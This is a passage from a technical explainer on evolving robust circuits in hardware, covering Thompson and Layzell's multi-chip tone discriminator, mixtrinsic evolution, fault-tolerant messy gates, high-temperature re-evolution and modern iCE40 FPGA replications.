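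The search kept a single candidate instead of a population of 50. To make a variant, the computer picked a cell at random, then one of its multiplexers at random, and switched it to a different input. It did this three times, so each variant differed from its parent in at most three of the 1,000 multiplexers. One multiplexer in ten controlled the use of the clock, so about 27 per cent of variants (1 − 0.9³) included a change to at least one of these.

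If the variant scored worse than its parent, the computer undid the changes. Otherwise the variant became the new parent. Keeping variants with equal scores let the candidate drift along the neutral paths that Harvey had described, which Silva and Floriano treat as the basis of the method.

Another reason for making small changes to one candidate was to save time. Some of the chips had only a slow serial interface, and the computer could rewrite just the parts that had changed. Switching between 50 different strings would have meant rewriting much more. But the search no longer had a pool of close relatives, so the single candidate had to tolerate every condition itself. One such relative had rescued the 1996 result when Thompson moved the circuit across the chip.

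### Why the worst chip set the score

The test played 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones in random order, with equal numbers of each. Each tone lasted 100 milliseconds, a fifth as long as in 1996. An analog integrator on each chip's output measured the average voltage during each tone. For a test of T tones, each chip received the score

E = 1/(2T) × | (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − (sum of the 10 kHz readings) | − P

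where P is a penalty for unsteady output. The candidate's fitness was the lowest of the four scores:

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

If the readings are in volts, E without the penalty is a quarter of the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two tones. A perfect circuit has a difference of 5 volts and scores 1.25.

The invented example below shows why the choice of the minimum matters. Circuit A is perfect on three chips but useless on the fourth, where its output is the same for both tones. Circuit B is mediocre on every chip, where its outputs for the two tones differ by only 3.2 volts.

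| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Circuit B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Circuit A has the higher average score, although it fails completely on one chip in four. If A were a variant of B, a search scored by the average would replace B, which partly works on every chip, with A. Scoring by the minimum would rank B higher, and the computer would undo the change.

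Using the minimum also directs selection towards the weakest chip. Suppose a variant of B reaches 1.25 on the first three chips and stays at 0.80 on the fourth. Its fitness is still 0.80, so apart from measurement noise the change is neutral. The search can keep the variant, but a later mutation could destroy the gains without lowering fitness, as long as the first three chips all still scored at least 0.80. Only an improvement on the fourth chip would raise fitness. Once its score passed that of another chip, that other chip would become the one to improve.

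Testing on several chips makes progress harder, since a mutation that helps on one chip may do harm on another. If such a mutation had an independent, even chance of being harmless on each of the other three chips, only one in eight would be harmless on all of them. Chips of the same model are much more alike than this assumes, so the slowdown was probably smaller. Mutations that rely on one chip's peculiarities would be the most likely to do harm on the others, and these are the ones the method is meant to reject.

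Because the formula used an absolute value, each chip could score well whichever tone gave the higher output. A circuit that went high for 1 kHz on one chip and low for 1 kHz on another would have received full marks on both, but a user would have had to check each chip before relying on it. Fixing the direction in advance, or subtracting the readings in the same order on every chip, would have prevented this. Nothing in Silva and Floriano's account suggests that the final circuit behaved this way.

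The formula also lacked the constants that, in 1996, had given a score of zero to circuits that simply copied their input to their output. The constants may have been less necessary here because the search began with a candidate, found by random testing, that already did better than a trivial circuit.

### A penalty for glitches

Very short errors barely change the average voltage of an output. If the output should stay at 5 volts but drops to zero ten times for 100 nanoseconds each, it is wrong for a total of one microsecond during a 100-millisecond tone, and the average falls by only 50 millionths of a volt. A device that counted changes in the output would still receive ten false signals.

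The penalty dealt with this by counting the falls from high to low:

P = w × 1/(2T) × (sum over all T tones of max(R − 1, 0))

Here w is a weight and R is the number of times the output falls during a tone, capped at 255, the largest number that fits in eight bits. The formula ignores one fall per tone because the output may have to drop once when the tone changes. A circuit that copied the 10 kHz tone would easily reach the cap, since that tone falls 1,000 times in 100 milliseconds.

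Suppose T is 10, w is 0.01, and the ten glitches occur in each of the five tones for which the output should be high. Nine falls count in each of these tones, for a total of 45, so the penalty is 0.01 × 45 / 20 = 0.0225. That is nearly 2 per cent of a perfect score, whereas the loss through the average voltage would be about a thousandth of 1 per cent.

The weight started at zero, so glitches carried no penalty early in the run. This was probably important, because an early penalty could have made a constant voltage score better than a noisy but useful response. The original tone discriminator had produced irregular waveforms for more than a thousand generations before it developed a clean output.

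### What the final circuit could withstand

According to Silva and Floriano, the final circuit worked well on every chip and in every condition that Thompson and Layzell tried. It still worked at −50 °C, 30 degrees below the lower limit that Davidson gave for a microprocessor. The original circuit made errors at 23.5 °C.

The new circuit also ran for 24 hours, long enough for about 86 million pulses of a continuous 1 kHz tone, without an unwanted change in its output. This was a useful check because the search allowed free-running loops, which could fail too slowly for the rig's short tests to detect.

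The circuit's one weakness was that it needed several cycles to switch its output when the tone changed, while the original circuit could decide at the end of a single pulse. Shortening this delay would have improved the score only slightly, because three cycles of the slower tone take 3 milliseconds, or 3 per cent of the time over which the integrator averaged the output. For the faster tone, the figure is 0.3 per cent.

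These results are impressive for an evolved circuit, but Silva and Floriano do not say which chips were new to it, the highest temperature tested or the range of supply voltages. Success on the four chips in the rig shows that the search met its target, but a fifth chip would give better evidence of portability because selection could not have fitted the circuit to it.

### A circuit that a logic simulator could reproduce

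The way the circuit worked is stronger evidence of portability. Thompson and Layzell had failed to reproduce the original tone discriminator in PSPICE. For this circuit, they used the program as a digital simulator, in which every signal was either 0 or 1 and each component had a stated delay between input and output. The simulated circuit worked well, and Silva and Floriano report that it needed no fine adjustment of the simulator's settings.

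The final circuit therefore did not need leakage currents, coupling between neighbouring wires or any other effect that the simulator left out. It also did not depend on finely adjusted delays. The original circuit had needed grey cells to keep certain signals on time, and an effect like that would be hard to maintain on four chips at once.

The final circuit did use the clock. In their slides, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, Silva and Floriano (2009) mark which cells in the working part of the circuit used clocked flip-flops. The core of the mechanism was a three-cell oscillator. It switched an odd number of times for one tone, ending in the opposite state from where it started, and an even number of times for the other, returning to its starting state.

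By itself, this core would have given a constant output for one tone and an output that alternated on every cycle for the other. The remaining cells corrected the alternating output by feeding a delayed signal back into the core, so the circuit held a steady voltage for both tones.

The students told their class in their slides that nobody could explain exactly why the circuit worked. Their written report, dated twelve days later, still describes the behaviour as not fully understood, although it covers the three-cell core and the simulation. Once a simulator can reproduce a circuit from its logic and delays, an engineer can follow every signal in it, however odd the design looks. The original tone discriminator is therefore a better example of a circuit with an unexplained step.

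If the input to a flip-flop changes too close to a clock tick, the stored value is uncertain. Engineers try to prevent such timing violations or contain their effects, but the simulator found them in one cell of the evolved circuit, where a fed-back signal entered. The circuit apparently tolerated them, since it ran for a day without an output error.

The circuit thus became robust by giving up unmodelled analog effects, but it did not return to conventional digital design. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) argues that conventional methods consider only limited regions of the space of possible circuits and that evolution can explore some of the rest. The original tone discriminator lay outside those regions because it used physics that the digital abstraction ignores. The robust version obeyed the abstraction and broke only the rules that make digital circuits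 easy for people to design.

The result does not show that the unconventional region contains better circuits. With a clock available, an engineer could solve the same problem by counting ticks, and a counter could respond faster than the evolved circuit did. A single circuit for a simple task is too little evidence for Silva and Floriano's conclusion that a genetic algorithm does not need conventional design rules and that these rules only limit what it can find.

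It is also unclear how much of the robustness came from the four chips and how much from the clock, because the 2000 experiment changed both, along with the search algorithm. A search on one chip with a clock might have produced a digital circuit anyway, because the clock offered an easy way to measure time. Or it might have produced a circuit that used the clock for part of the job and that chip's peculiarities for the rest. A run with a clock and one chip, and another with four chips and no clock, would have helped to separate these causes, but Silva and Floriano mention neither.

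The search itself had to run on hardware because simulation was too slow. On a 233-megahertz Pentium, PSPICE took more than 60,000 times as long as the real circuit, so a one-second test of ten tones would have taken about 17 hours, and testing 1,000 candidates would have taken almost two years. A simulator that calculated values only at clock ticks would have been much faster, but it could not have represented free-running cells.

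### Conditions that stayed the same

Testing under varied conditions removes a circuit's dependence on a condition only if that condition varies. All four chips were XC6216s and took their clock from the same crystal, so selection did not favour circuits that could tolerate a different clock frequency. This omission was reasonable, because a crystal is cheap and a user can supply one of the right frequency, but the crystal was still part of the circuit's environment.

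The tones also stayed the same. If the core's decision depended on whether the oscillator switched an odd or even number of times during a half-cycle, a small change in the input frequency could reverse the result. An oscillator that switched on every tick would switch 3,000 times during a pulse of the slower tone, so lengthening the pulse by one part in 3,000 would add one more switch and reverse the result. An oscillator that switched only three times would tolerate a much larger change. Silva and Floriano do not give the rate or describe tests at other frequencies, so the circuit's tolerance is unknown. Thompson had measured this tolerance for the original circuit.

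The rig used two manufacturers, two temperatures and two voltages, but its four chips could not cover all eight combinations at the same time. If no chip was both hot and at low voltage, a circuit that failed only in that combination would have kept its full score.

Gordon and Bentley list generalization as one of the three main areas of research in evolvable hardware, along with innovation and evolvability. They also argue that the best way to evaluate a circuit during evolution is as a black box, judging only what it does. This lets the search find unfamiliar designs, but a circuit that will work on every chip can get the same score as one that works only on the chips in the rig. Thompson and Layzell could tell the two apart more confidently because they looked inside the final circuit afterwards. Manufacturers test their chips to ensure that the digital abstraction holds, so a circuit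 that relies only on that abstraction has a good chance of working on chips outside the rig.

Layzell's receivers show how a shared condition could defeat the method. If he had scored each candidate on four evolvable motherboards with different transistors and at different temperatures, but in the same room, all four could have picked up the same signals from the computers there. The lowest score might then have been almost as high as the highest. To select against the receivers, he would have had to move one board elsewhere or switch off the computers during some tests, which he would have done only if he already suspected that the computers mattered.

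## Other routes to circuits that survive a change of conditions

Thompson and Layzell simulated their robust circuit only after evolving it, so nothing in the search had required it to work in a simulator. At about the same time, Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) scored circuits partly on how well their behaviour agreed with a simulator. Other researchers evolved circuits in simulators whose gates were deliberately unreliable. The JPL group also tried evolving a new circuit whenever heat made the old one fail.

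### Scoring in a simulator and on the chip

Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, doubted that testing a circuit on several chips would guarantee that it worked on another. They thought testing across every temperature, supply voltage and radiation level would be practical only for simple circuits. They wanted circuits that an engineer could also analyse in a simulator under conditions the hardware tests had not covered.

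The experiments used a field-programmable transistor array, which resembles an FPGA but lets the user connect individual transistors. The search tried to evolve an AND gate using one cell of the array, which has eight transistors and 24 switches. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 30 generations. About 20 runs scored every candidate in a simulator, and about 20 others did so on the chip.

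The group describes two of the best circuits from the last generation evolved in simulation. One also worked on the chip. The other scored higher because the fitness function rewarded a higher voltage for a logical 1, but its output on the chip was unusable. A circuit evolved on the chip worked well there but failed in the simulator. These examples do not show how often circuits failed to transfer.

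Part of the mismatch came from physics that the simulator simplified or left out, and part came from how the group used the chip. Charge left behind by one candidate could affect the next, and some circuits looked good during the rapid sequence of tests but failed when the group tested them alone. Similarly, some of Layzell's oscillators worked only if the computer set the switches in a particular order. In a simulator, a circuit cannot benefit from its predecessor's charge because each candidate starts afresh.

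Stoica and colleagues called their remedy mixtrinsic evolution, and they tried two versions. In the combined version, every candidate runs in both settings and receives the average of its two scores:

F = (F_chip + F_simulator) / 2

In the complementary version, each candidate runs in only one setting, the simulator or the chip, chosen at random with equal probability. A circuit that works only in the simulator may be tested only there for a few generations, but if the computer retests it every generation, the chance of this happening five times in a row is 1 in 32. This version needs half as many tests as the other, and the experimenter can save more time by sending a larger share of candidates to the faster setting.

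The group ran each version five times. In every run, the best six circuits of the final generation behaved similarly on the chip and in the simulator. Ten runs on a two-input gate are a small sample, but one would expect this result from the scoring.

The combined score limits the search to physics that the simulator contains. The 1996 tone discriminator never worked in PSPICE, so it would have received at most about half the maximum score. Stoica and colleagues saw this restriction as an advantage, because a circuit that does not depend on one manufacturing process is more likely to work on other hardware and easier to patent. They also tried the reverse, favouring unmodelled physics by dividing a circuit's score on the chip by its score in the simulator. In preliminary runs, this produced circuits that worked on the chip but failed in the simulator.

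### Faults that the simulator and the chip can share

A circuit can behave identically in both settings and still be useless, because both tests may apply the same inputs for the same few milliseconds. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes several evolved gates with this kind of flaw. One NAND gate gave the right output when its inputs changed every few microseconds but the wrong output when they changed over seconds. Such a circuit works only if its inputs switch before stored charge leaks away. An OR gate passed a test that applied the four input combinations in one fixed order, but its output fell very slowly after input changes that the test had not included. An AND gate worked with a fixed capacitor at its output but gave degraded voltages when it drove a copy of itself.

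A human designer assumes that a logic gate should work at any speed up to its limit and with any order of inputs. The fitness function has to include these requirements explicitly, and each one makes the test longer. For a two-input gate, the group replaced a sequence of four input combinations with one of seven, which covered the changes that mattered. They also simulated a much longer period, 1.5 seconds, to expose gates that relied on stored charge.

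To avoid gates that could not drive one another, they allowed the circuit's inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors, which draw almost no current. This conventional design rule shortened the search by nearly a factor of ten. Narrowing the search space helped here, at least for a task that engineers already understood.

With these precautions, the group evolved a small circuit that acts as a NAND gate at one supply voltage and a NOR gate at another, and had it manufactured as a fixed circuit. The chip behaved much as the simulator had predicted. The group reported that it was the first fabricated circuit whose layout of connections came from evolution. The search used a single simplified simulator model, and the group checked the final circuit against a fuller model afterwards. The chip is therefore good evidence for careful testing, but little evidence for or against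 scoring circuits with a mixture of hardware and software.

### Evolving with messy gates

A simulated logic gate normally obeys its truth table exactly, so a search that uses such gates has no reason to favour circuits that tolerate imperfect ones. In 2001 Miller and Hartmann, in *Untidy Evolution*, replaced the perfect gates with "messy" ones. Each was a multiplexer with the output

y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

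Here a and b are the two signals the gate chooses between, and c is the control signal. The messiness m is the same for the whole circuit, and r is a random number between −1 and 1 that differs from gate to gate. If m is zero and the inputs are 0s and 1s, the gate is an ordinary multiplexer. Otherwise its output can be any number. The simulator rounds only the circuit's final outputs to 0 or 1.

At a messiness of 0.25, one gate can shift a signal by up to 0.25, which the rounding removes. But unlike real logic gates, these gates pass small errors on instead of correcting them, so three such shifts in the same direction can turn a 0 into a 1. Miller and Hartmann wanted to see what a search would do with components that had some simulated physics of their own, and did not intend the model to be realistic electronics.

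The task was to multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 3. There are 16 pairs of inputs and four output bits for each, so a perfect circuit gets 64 bits right. The computer tested every candidate with 15 sets of random numbers, and the search ended only when a circuit was perfect with all 15. Each gate keeps the same random number throughout a set, so the procedure resembles testing each circuit on 15 chips with different manufacturing variations.

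The finished circuits lost little of their score when tested with new random numbers, and those evolved with more messiness tolerated increased noise better. But the search took much longer, rising from an average of about 2,000 generations with perfect gates to more than 30,000 with a messiness of 0.25. *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, an earlier version of the work, describes the growth as seemingly exponential. Each messy circuit also needs 15 tests instead of the one needed with perfect gates, so the total amount of testing could rise by a factor of more than 200.

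In a further experiment, Miller and Hartmann gave each gate one random number and kept it for the entire run. Some of the resulting multipliers used only six gates, although seven appears to be the minimum with perfect multiplexers of the same types. Because the noise did not vary, evolution could exploit the errors of individual gates. Something similar happened on Thompson's chip, but in this simulation the experimenters could inspect every number involved. They tested these circuits with the same random numbers as during evolution, so the results do not show that the smaller designs are portable.

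### How many broken gates the circuits tolerated

Miller and Hartmann also tested the circuits with more severe damage, fixing the outputs of randomly chosen gates at 1. Among small circuits, they saw no clear difference between those evolved with messy gates and those evolved with perfect ones. They therefore rewarded larger circuits, up to a limit of 30 gates, and accepted some that made mistakes before any gate failed. They then broke as many as six gates, a fifth of a 30-gate circuit. As more gates failed, the number of correct bits fell more gradually in the circuits evolved at a messiness of 0.25 than in the others, even though no gate had failed during the search.

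The score counts correct bits, and one wrong bit makes a product wrong, so a multiplier with a fifth of its gates broken could score well and still give wrong answers. The scale is also generous. The full table of answers contains 50 zeros and 14 ones (the paper prints these two numbers the wrong way round), so a circuit that always outputs zero would get 50 of the 64 bits right.

Engineers usually protect a critical circuit with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies do the same calculation and a majority vote decides the output. Miller and Hartmann did not compare their circuits with a conventional design, but by a rough count, a triplicated multiplier would fit within the 30-gate limit. Three copies of the seven-gate multiplier need 21 gates. A majority vote can be built from two of the same multiplexers, so voting on four output bits needs eight more, for a total of 29. If the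 gates were otherwise perfect, this circuit would still give every product correctly after any one of the 21 gates in the copies failed, but a fault in a voting gate could cause errors.

Hartmann later worked with Pauline Haddow and others in Norway on both adders and multipliers, using simulations in which gates could fail during evolution as well as produce noise. In *Addressing the Metric Challenge* (2007), Haddow, Hartmann and Djupdal conceded that most problems in the field, including their own, might count as "toy problems". They called for measures for fairly comparing evolved and traditional fault-tolerant circuits.

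Including faults in the score seems to work better than noise alone. Miller and Hartmann found that it gave stronger tolerance but took more computation. In *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, Canham and Tyrrell (2002) reported that an oscillator evolved this way for an FPGA was 12 times as fault-tolerant as a control oscillator.

The kind of fault present during evolution also affects the size of the circuit. Noise in every gate favoured smaller multipliers, probably because each extra gate added another error. Gate failures favour larger circuits, since a spare gate can take over from a broken one. Milano and Nolfi (2016), in *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability*, found that digital circuits evolved with faults were larger than those evolved without them. The larger circuits also withstood mutations better and were more likely to produce improved offspring, so some of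 the extra gates may have helped the search as well as the finished circuit.

### A new circuit for each temperature

A portable design has to work in every condition with the same connections. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, dropped this requirement. They evolved a circuit at room temperature, heated the chip until the circuit failed, and ran the search again on the hot chip. This method only needs a circuit that works with the transistors as they are at the new temperature.

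The work was for spacecraft, which may have to operate on the surface of Venus at more than 460 °C. The JPL group used a newer version of its transistor array, which could implement both analog and digital circuits. It had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches, and about 5,000 bits configured the whole chip. A jet of hot air heated the silicon while a ceramic shield protected the package. A separate processor ran the search and could finish a typical run in about 20 seconds, because each candidate's test took less than two milliseconds.

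In the hottest test, the group evolved a half-wave rectifier, which lets through one half of each cycle of a wave and holds its output steady during the other. They scored each circuit by its total error. At room temperature, the error fell from an average of about 100,000 in the initial population to about 4,500 for the final circuit. That circuit no longer worked properly at 280 °C, but a new search on the hot chip found one with an error of about 6,000. The group also recovered an amplifier at 245 °C. One cell held a conventional operational amplifier, and the search changed only the three cells that fed its output back to its input.

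The filter was less successful. It had to pass a 1 kilohertz tone and block a 10 kilohertz tone, using ten cells. The table gives each tone's output strength as a multiple of its input strength, converted from the group's measurements in decibels.

| Circuit and temperature | 1 kHz tone | 10 kHz tone | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit at 27 °C | 1.5 | 0.28 | 5.4 |
| Original circuit at 230 °C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
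| New circuit, evolved at 230 °C | 1.1 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

The new circuit restored most of the wanted tone's strength, but it acted more like an amplifier than a filter, letting through nearly twice as much of the unwanted tone as the room-temperature circuit had.

Re-evolution became impossible above 280 °C because parasitic currents grew so large that the chip's switches acted as fixed resistors whatever their control voltage. The search could no longer change the circuit. This limit is far below the temperature of Venus, but the group suggested that materials such as silicon carbide could raise it.

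The processor that ran the search stayed at room temperature, but on a real mission it might have to survive the same heat as the circuit it was repairing. Kumar (2005), in *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, identified this as the remaining problem and described tests of supporting components between −180 and 120 °C. The rectifier had recovered at 280 °C, 160 degrees above the upper limit of those tests.

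### Greenwood's deadline

A search that always finds a working circuit may still find it too late. Greenwood argued in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* that fault recovery is a real-time task, so it must be guaranteed to restore the right function before the fault causes further harm. For example, if a system can survive overheating for only five minutes, a repair that takes six minutes is a failure.

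Greenwood's main example is a satellite with a chip that controls the position of its antenna. As the components age, a genetic algorithm evolves a new controller, with a population of 100 over 500 generations. Writing a configuration takes 3.8 milliseconds, and measuring how the antenna system responds takes 625. The total time is

50,000 × 0.6288 s ≈ 31,400 s ≈ 8.7 hours

The paper gives the number of candidates as 500,000, but 500 generations of 100 make 50,000, the number that gives 8.7 hours. This is fast enough if the satellite must contact the ground within ten hours of the fault, but too slow if it must do so within six.

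A faster chip would hardly help, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the antenna system to respond. The JPL array takes 0.008 milliseconds to configure instead of 3.8, which would save only about three minutes over the whole run. Greenwood notes that some control systems take two minutes to settle after a change. At two minutes per test, even the 900 or so candidates of the JPL group's AND-gate runs would take 30 hours.

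The 20-second runs at JPL show that the objection does not rule out re-evolution in general. Rectifiers and amplifiers respond within milliseconds, so a search can test thousands of them before most deadlines. Fixing the number of generations limits how long the search takes, but a genetic algorithm relies on chance and may end without a working circuit. Keymeulen and colleagues show successful recoveries but don't report how often repeated runs succeed, which an engineer would need to know to judge whether re-evolution is likely to meet a deadline.

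### Efficiency, freedom and certification

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on who has to trust the circuit. A manufacturer of aircraft or medical equipment normally wants to test a design thoroughly, have it certified, and then produce it without changes. Mixtrinsic evolution suits this best, because an engineer can study the finished circuit in a simulator. But the search cannot use any physics that the simulator omits, including whatever timed the pulses in the tone discriminator.

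Evolution with simulated noise and faults also produces a fixed design, but it takes more computing time and, when gates can fail, usually more gates. The resulting circuits tolerate only the kinds of damage included in the model. Simulated messy multiplexers do not heat up, leak charge or interfere with their neighbours, so a circuit that survives their errors must still be tested on a chip.

Re-evolution lets the search exploit whatever properties the chip has at that moment, and it can respond to damage that nobody predicted. But no engineer has examined the new circuit before it goes into service, and its only test may have lasted two milliseconds. A test that short can miss faults like that of the evolved NAND gate, which worked over microseconds but failed over seconds. A longer test would catch more of these faults but make the system more likely to miss Greenwood's deadline.

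Keymeulen and colleagues mention the compromise of evolving circuits for different temperatures before launch and storing them in memory. Engineers could then test each circuit at length, and switching to it in flight would take milliseconds. But the stored circuits would cover only the conditions the engineers had foreseen, and each would have to work on the chip that flew, after years of ageing and radiation.

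## Repeating the experiments on modern chips

Anyone who wanted to check Thompson's results soon had trouble finding a suitable chip. Shortly after his experiments, Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included the XC6216 he had used. Newer FPGAs had far more cells, but their manufacturers no longer published the format of the configuration file. Direct evolution of FPGA configurations almost stopped for nearly two decades, until two programmers worked out the format of a cheap modern chip.

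### Why the configurations became unreadable

Researchers who mutate a configuration directly have to know what its bits do. Thompson could pick out the 1,800 bits for his corner of the chip because Xilinx had documented them. Manufacturers later kept such details secret, which Whitley and colleagues attribute to cost and security. Manufacturers also began to encrypt the configuration files, so flipping one bit of an encrypted file does not flip one switch on the chip.

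Some researchers got round this by working out parts of the format of later Xilinx chips. Others built a virtual chip, a conventional design that turns a modern FPGA into a grid of simpler cells with their settings in ordinary memory. The search changes only those settings, not the real configuration file. Hackaday's *yo dawg i heard you like fpgas* (2019) describes students at Cornell University who used this method to imitate Thompson's Xilinx chip inside a Cyclone V FPGA and tried to repeat the tone experiment. According to a reader's comment, they could not evolve a design.

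The same reader asked whether the physics of the real chip could "bleed" through to the virtual one. In principle it could, because the virtual cells are made of real transistors, and an unclocked loop through them still has analog behaviour. But each virtual cell needs several real cells, so its delays and stray capacitances would be quite different from those of an XC6216 cell.

A third option was to use a field-programmable transistor array, like the JPL group's chips. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved robot controllers on one in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*. Few laboratories have access to these arrays, whereas FPGAs are on general sale.

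Secrecy may not be the only reason the work stopped. Whitley and colleagues note that a 2018 review by Haddow and Tyrrell put more weight on long tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) makes a similar objection, that an evolutionary search must be run in full again for every circuit. It instead trains a neural network on many circuits in advance, and the network then sets a new circuit's logic functions without a search. The objection is strongest for circuits that work only on the chip where they evolved, since a manufacturer would need a new search for every chip it sold. An open format doesn't solve that problem, but it lets researchers measure how serious it is.

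### Project IceStorm

Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser published the bitstream format of the Lattice iCE40 family in 2015 as part of Project IceStorm, their set of documentation and tools. They wanted free design software for FPGAs and were not thinking of evolution. According to the project's documentation, they chose the iCE40 because it has a regular structure and few kinds of block.

One of Wolf and Lasser's programs converts a configuration file into text. Each logic block becomes a grid of 864 bits, with 16 rows and 54 columns. A second program translates the grid into a list of the block's functions and connections. To check their work, they converted configurations made by Lattice's own software back into circuit descriptions. The descriptions seemed correct in every case, and Wolf and Lasser are "pretty confident" that their documentation of two of the chips, the 1K and 8K, is complete.

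With these tools, a genetic algorithm can alter chosen bits in the text version, convert the result back and load it onto the chip. The documentation does not cover leakage currents or coupling between wires, but intrinsic evolution does not need that information.

### From 82,944 bits to a searchable string

Whitley and colleagues evolved circuits in the largest unbroken area of logic on an iCE40HX1K, a column 6 blocks wide and 16 high. Its 96 blocks are close in number to Thompson's 100 cells, but each block takes 864 bits to describe, so the full description has 82,944 bits, 46 times as many as Thompson's.

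The group therefore fixed most of the bits. Each block could receive signals only from its eight nearest neighbours, at most two at a time, and apply one logic function to these signals. The group switched off all but one of the eight logic elements in each block and excluded the chip's longer wires.

An XC6216 cell could compute one signal while letting others cross it. Whitley and colleagues disabled this on the iCE40 because it required complicated combinations of bits. This matters for any comparison with Thompson's 1996 experiment, because their set-up could not have produced a cell like his most important grey cell, the one at the bottom right, which had two working signals passing through it.

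Most random strings gave no useful output, often because nothing connected to the output pin. The computer therefore tried random strings, usually a few dozen, until one scored above zero, and built the first population from it. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds. Loading alone would take nearly five hours for a population of 50 over 100 generations, and ten days for a run as long as Thompson's, with 250,000 tests.

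### Scoring an unclocked circuit

The first task was to make the output vary as much as possible. A microcontroller read the output voltage 500 times, and the computer averaged the change from one reading to the next:

fitness = (sum of |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁|) / 500

where xᵢ is the i-th reading. Whitley and colleagues called this amplitude maximisation, but speed counts as well as size. On the scale in their graphs, where readings run from 0 to about 1,000, a full-height square wave that switched ten times during the test would score only 20. One that switched between every two readings would score about 1,000.

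The best score rose over 100 generations, with long periods of slow progress and a few sudden jumps. The researchers suggest that part of the network could develop while unconnected to the output, then affect the score all at once when a mutation connected it. The graph's scale ends at 140, so the winner was probably still far from the maximum. The run achieved its purpose of showing that direct evolution worked on the new chip.

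For the second task, the group returned to the Sussex group's 1995 target of an oscillator with a period of one millisecond. The microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was

fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target frequency and n is the count. A circuit that is 100 pulses out scores 0.01, one that is four out scores 0.25, and one that is a single pulse out scores 1. (An exact match would mean dividing by zero, so the software must treat it separately.)

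The best score reached a quarter of the maximum after 70 generations and the maximum five generations later. If the maximum on the graph is a score of 1, the error fell only from four pulses to one. This last jump may have been luck, because when Whitley and colleagues watched the final circuit for longer, its frequency wandered by as much as 100 hertz either side of the target. If a circuit's count is equally likely to fall anywhere within 100 of the target, it will come within one pulse of it about 1.5 per cent of the time. In a population of 50 such circuits, at least one would do so in about half of all generations.

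The output stayed high and dipped below 2 volts at irregular intervals, and the microcontroller counted each recovery as a pulse. The score depended only on the number of pulses in a second, so irregular spacing did not lower it. Layzell's score had penalized unsteady frequency, but his two-millisecond test was too short for the penalty to have much effect. A better test would last a full second and also penalize unsteady frequency, for example by requiring about 100 pulses in each tenth of a second.

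Whitley and colleagues also suspected that the steepness of their scoring formula was part of the problem. But they used tournament selection, in which candidates compete in small groups and the highest score wins regardless of the margin, so steepness alone should have had little effect. It matters more when a string's chance of breeding is proportional to its score, because a string with one lucky count can then dominate a generation.

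### A tone discriminator on the iCE40

In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator. The next year, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan of Leipzig University reported in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* that they had repeated Thompson's experiment by mapping the XC6200's structure onto an iCE40.

The two chips' structures suggest that such a mapping could use five iCE40 lookup tables for each XC6216 cell. Each iCE40 logic element has one lookup table, a 16-bit memory that stores an output for every combination of four inputs. One table can replace the XC6216 cell's function unit, whose inputs come from the cell's four neighbours. Four more can replace the cell's outputs, each by copying one of four signals. An iCE40 block has eight lookup tables, which is enough for one cell.

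A 10 by 10 array would need 500 lookup tables, or 460 without the 40 outputs that face the edge. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), the same three researchers used an evolved circuit as one of their test designs, and it occupied 462. The close match suggests, but does not prove, that they used a mapping of this kind.

Such a mapping preserves the old cell's logic but not its physics. The mutations that first let an ancestor of Thompson's circuit tell the tones apart changed only details such as the source of an unused input, and left its logic diagram the same. If the mapping converts each function unit into a table of outputs, a mutation like that doesn't change the table, so it has no effect on the new chip. A circuit evolved on the iCE40 would have to start telling the tones apart in some other way.

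The Leipzig group's set-up could also reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier ones, because it avoided starting separate programs for every candidate and wrote each configuration directly to the chip instead of storing it in flash memory first. If that figure is relative to the 3.5 seconds per load that Whitley and colleagues reported, each load takes about 0.03 seconds, and 250,000 loads take less than two hours instead of ten days.

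Shorter files can provide part of the saving. An iCE40 clears its configuration memory before loading a new circuit, so a file can leave out rows that contain only zeros. With this and four other methods, Fritzsch and colleagues shortened the evolved circuit's file from 135,180 bytes to 27,402. They estimate that such reductions save more than 11 hours over 250,000 loads. But if each candidate is still tested with five seconds of tones, as in 1996, the tones alone take more than 14 days. Any further large saving would have to come from shorter tests, which make small improvements harder to detect.

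This success makes it less likely that the XC6216 was uniquely suited to the task, but it does not show that the new circuit measures time the way the old one did. A hundred cells might solve the problem with logic and delays alone, for example with a fast ring oscillator and several storage loops that count its cycles. Thompson and Layzell reached their conclusion about the 1996 circuit only after simulations and a rebuilt version had failed. The iCE40 circuit would need the same tests before anyone could conclude that it also depends on an effect outside the digital model.

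### Evolving the lookup tables alone

Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory avoided the secret formats in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024). They used a Xilinx Zynq, which has lookup tables that a running design can rewrite in less than a microsecond. They connected 100 of these tables at random, kept the wiring fixed and evolved only the tables' contents. Each table has five inputs, so together they hold 3,200 bits.

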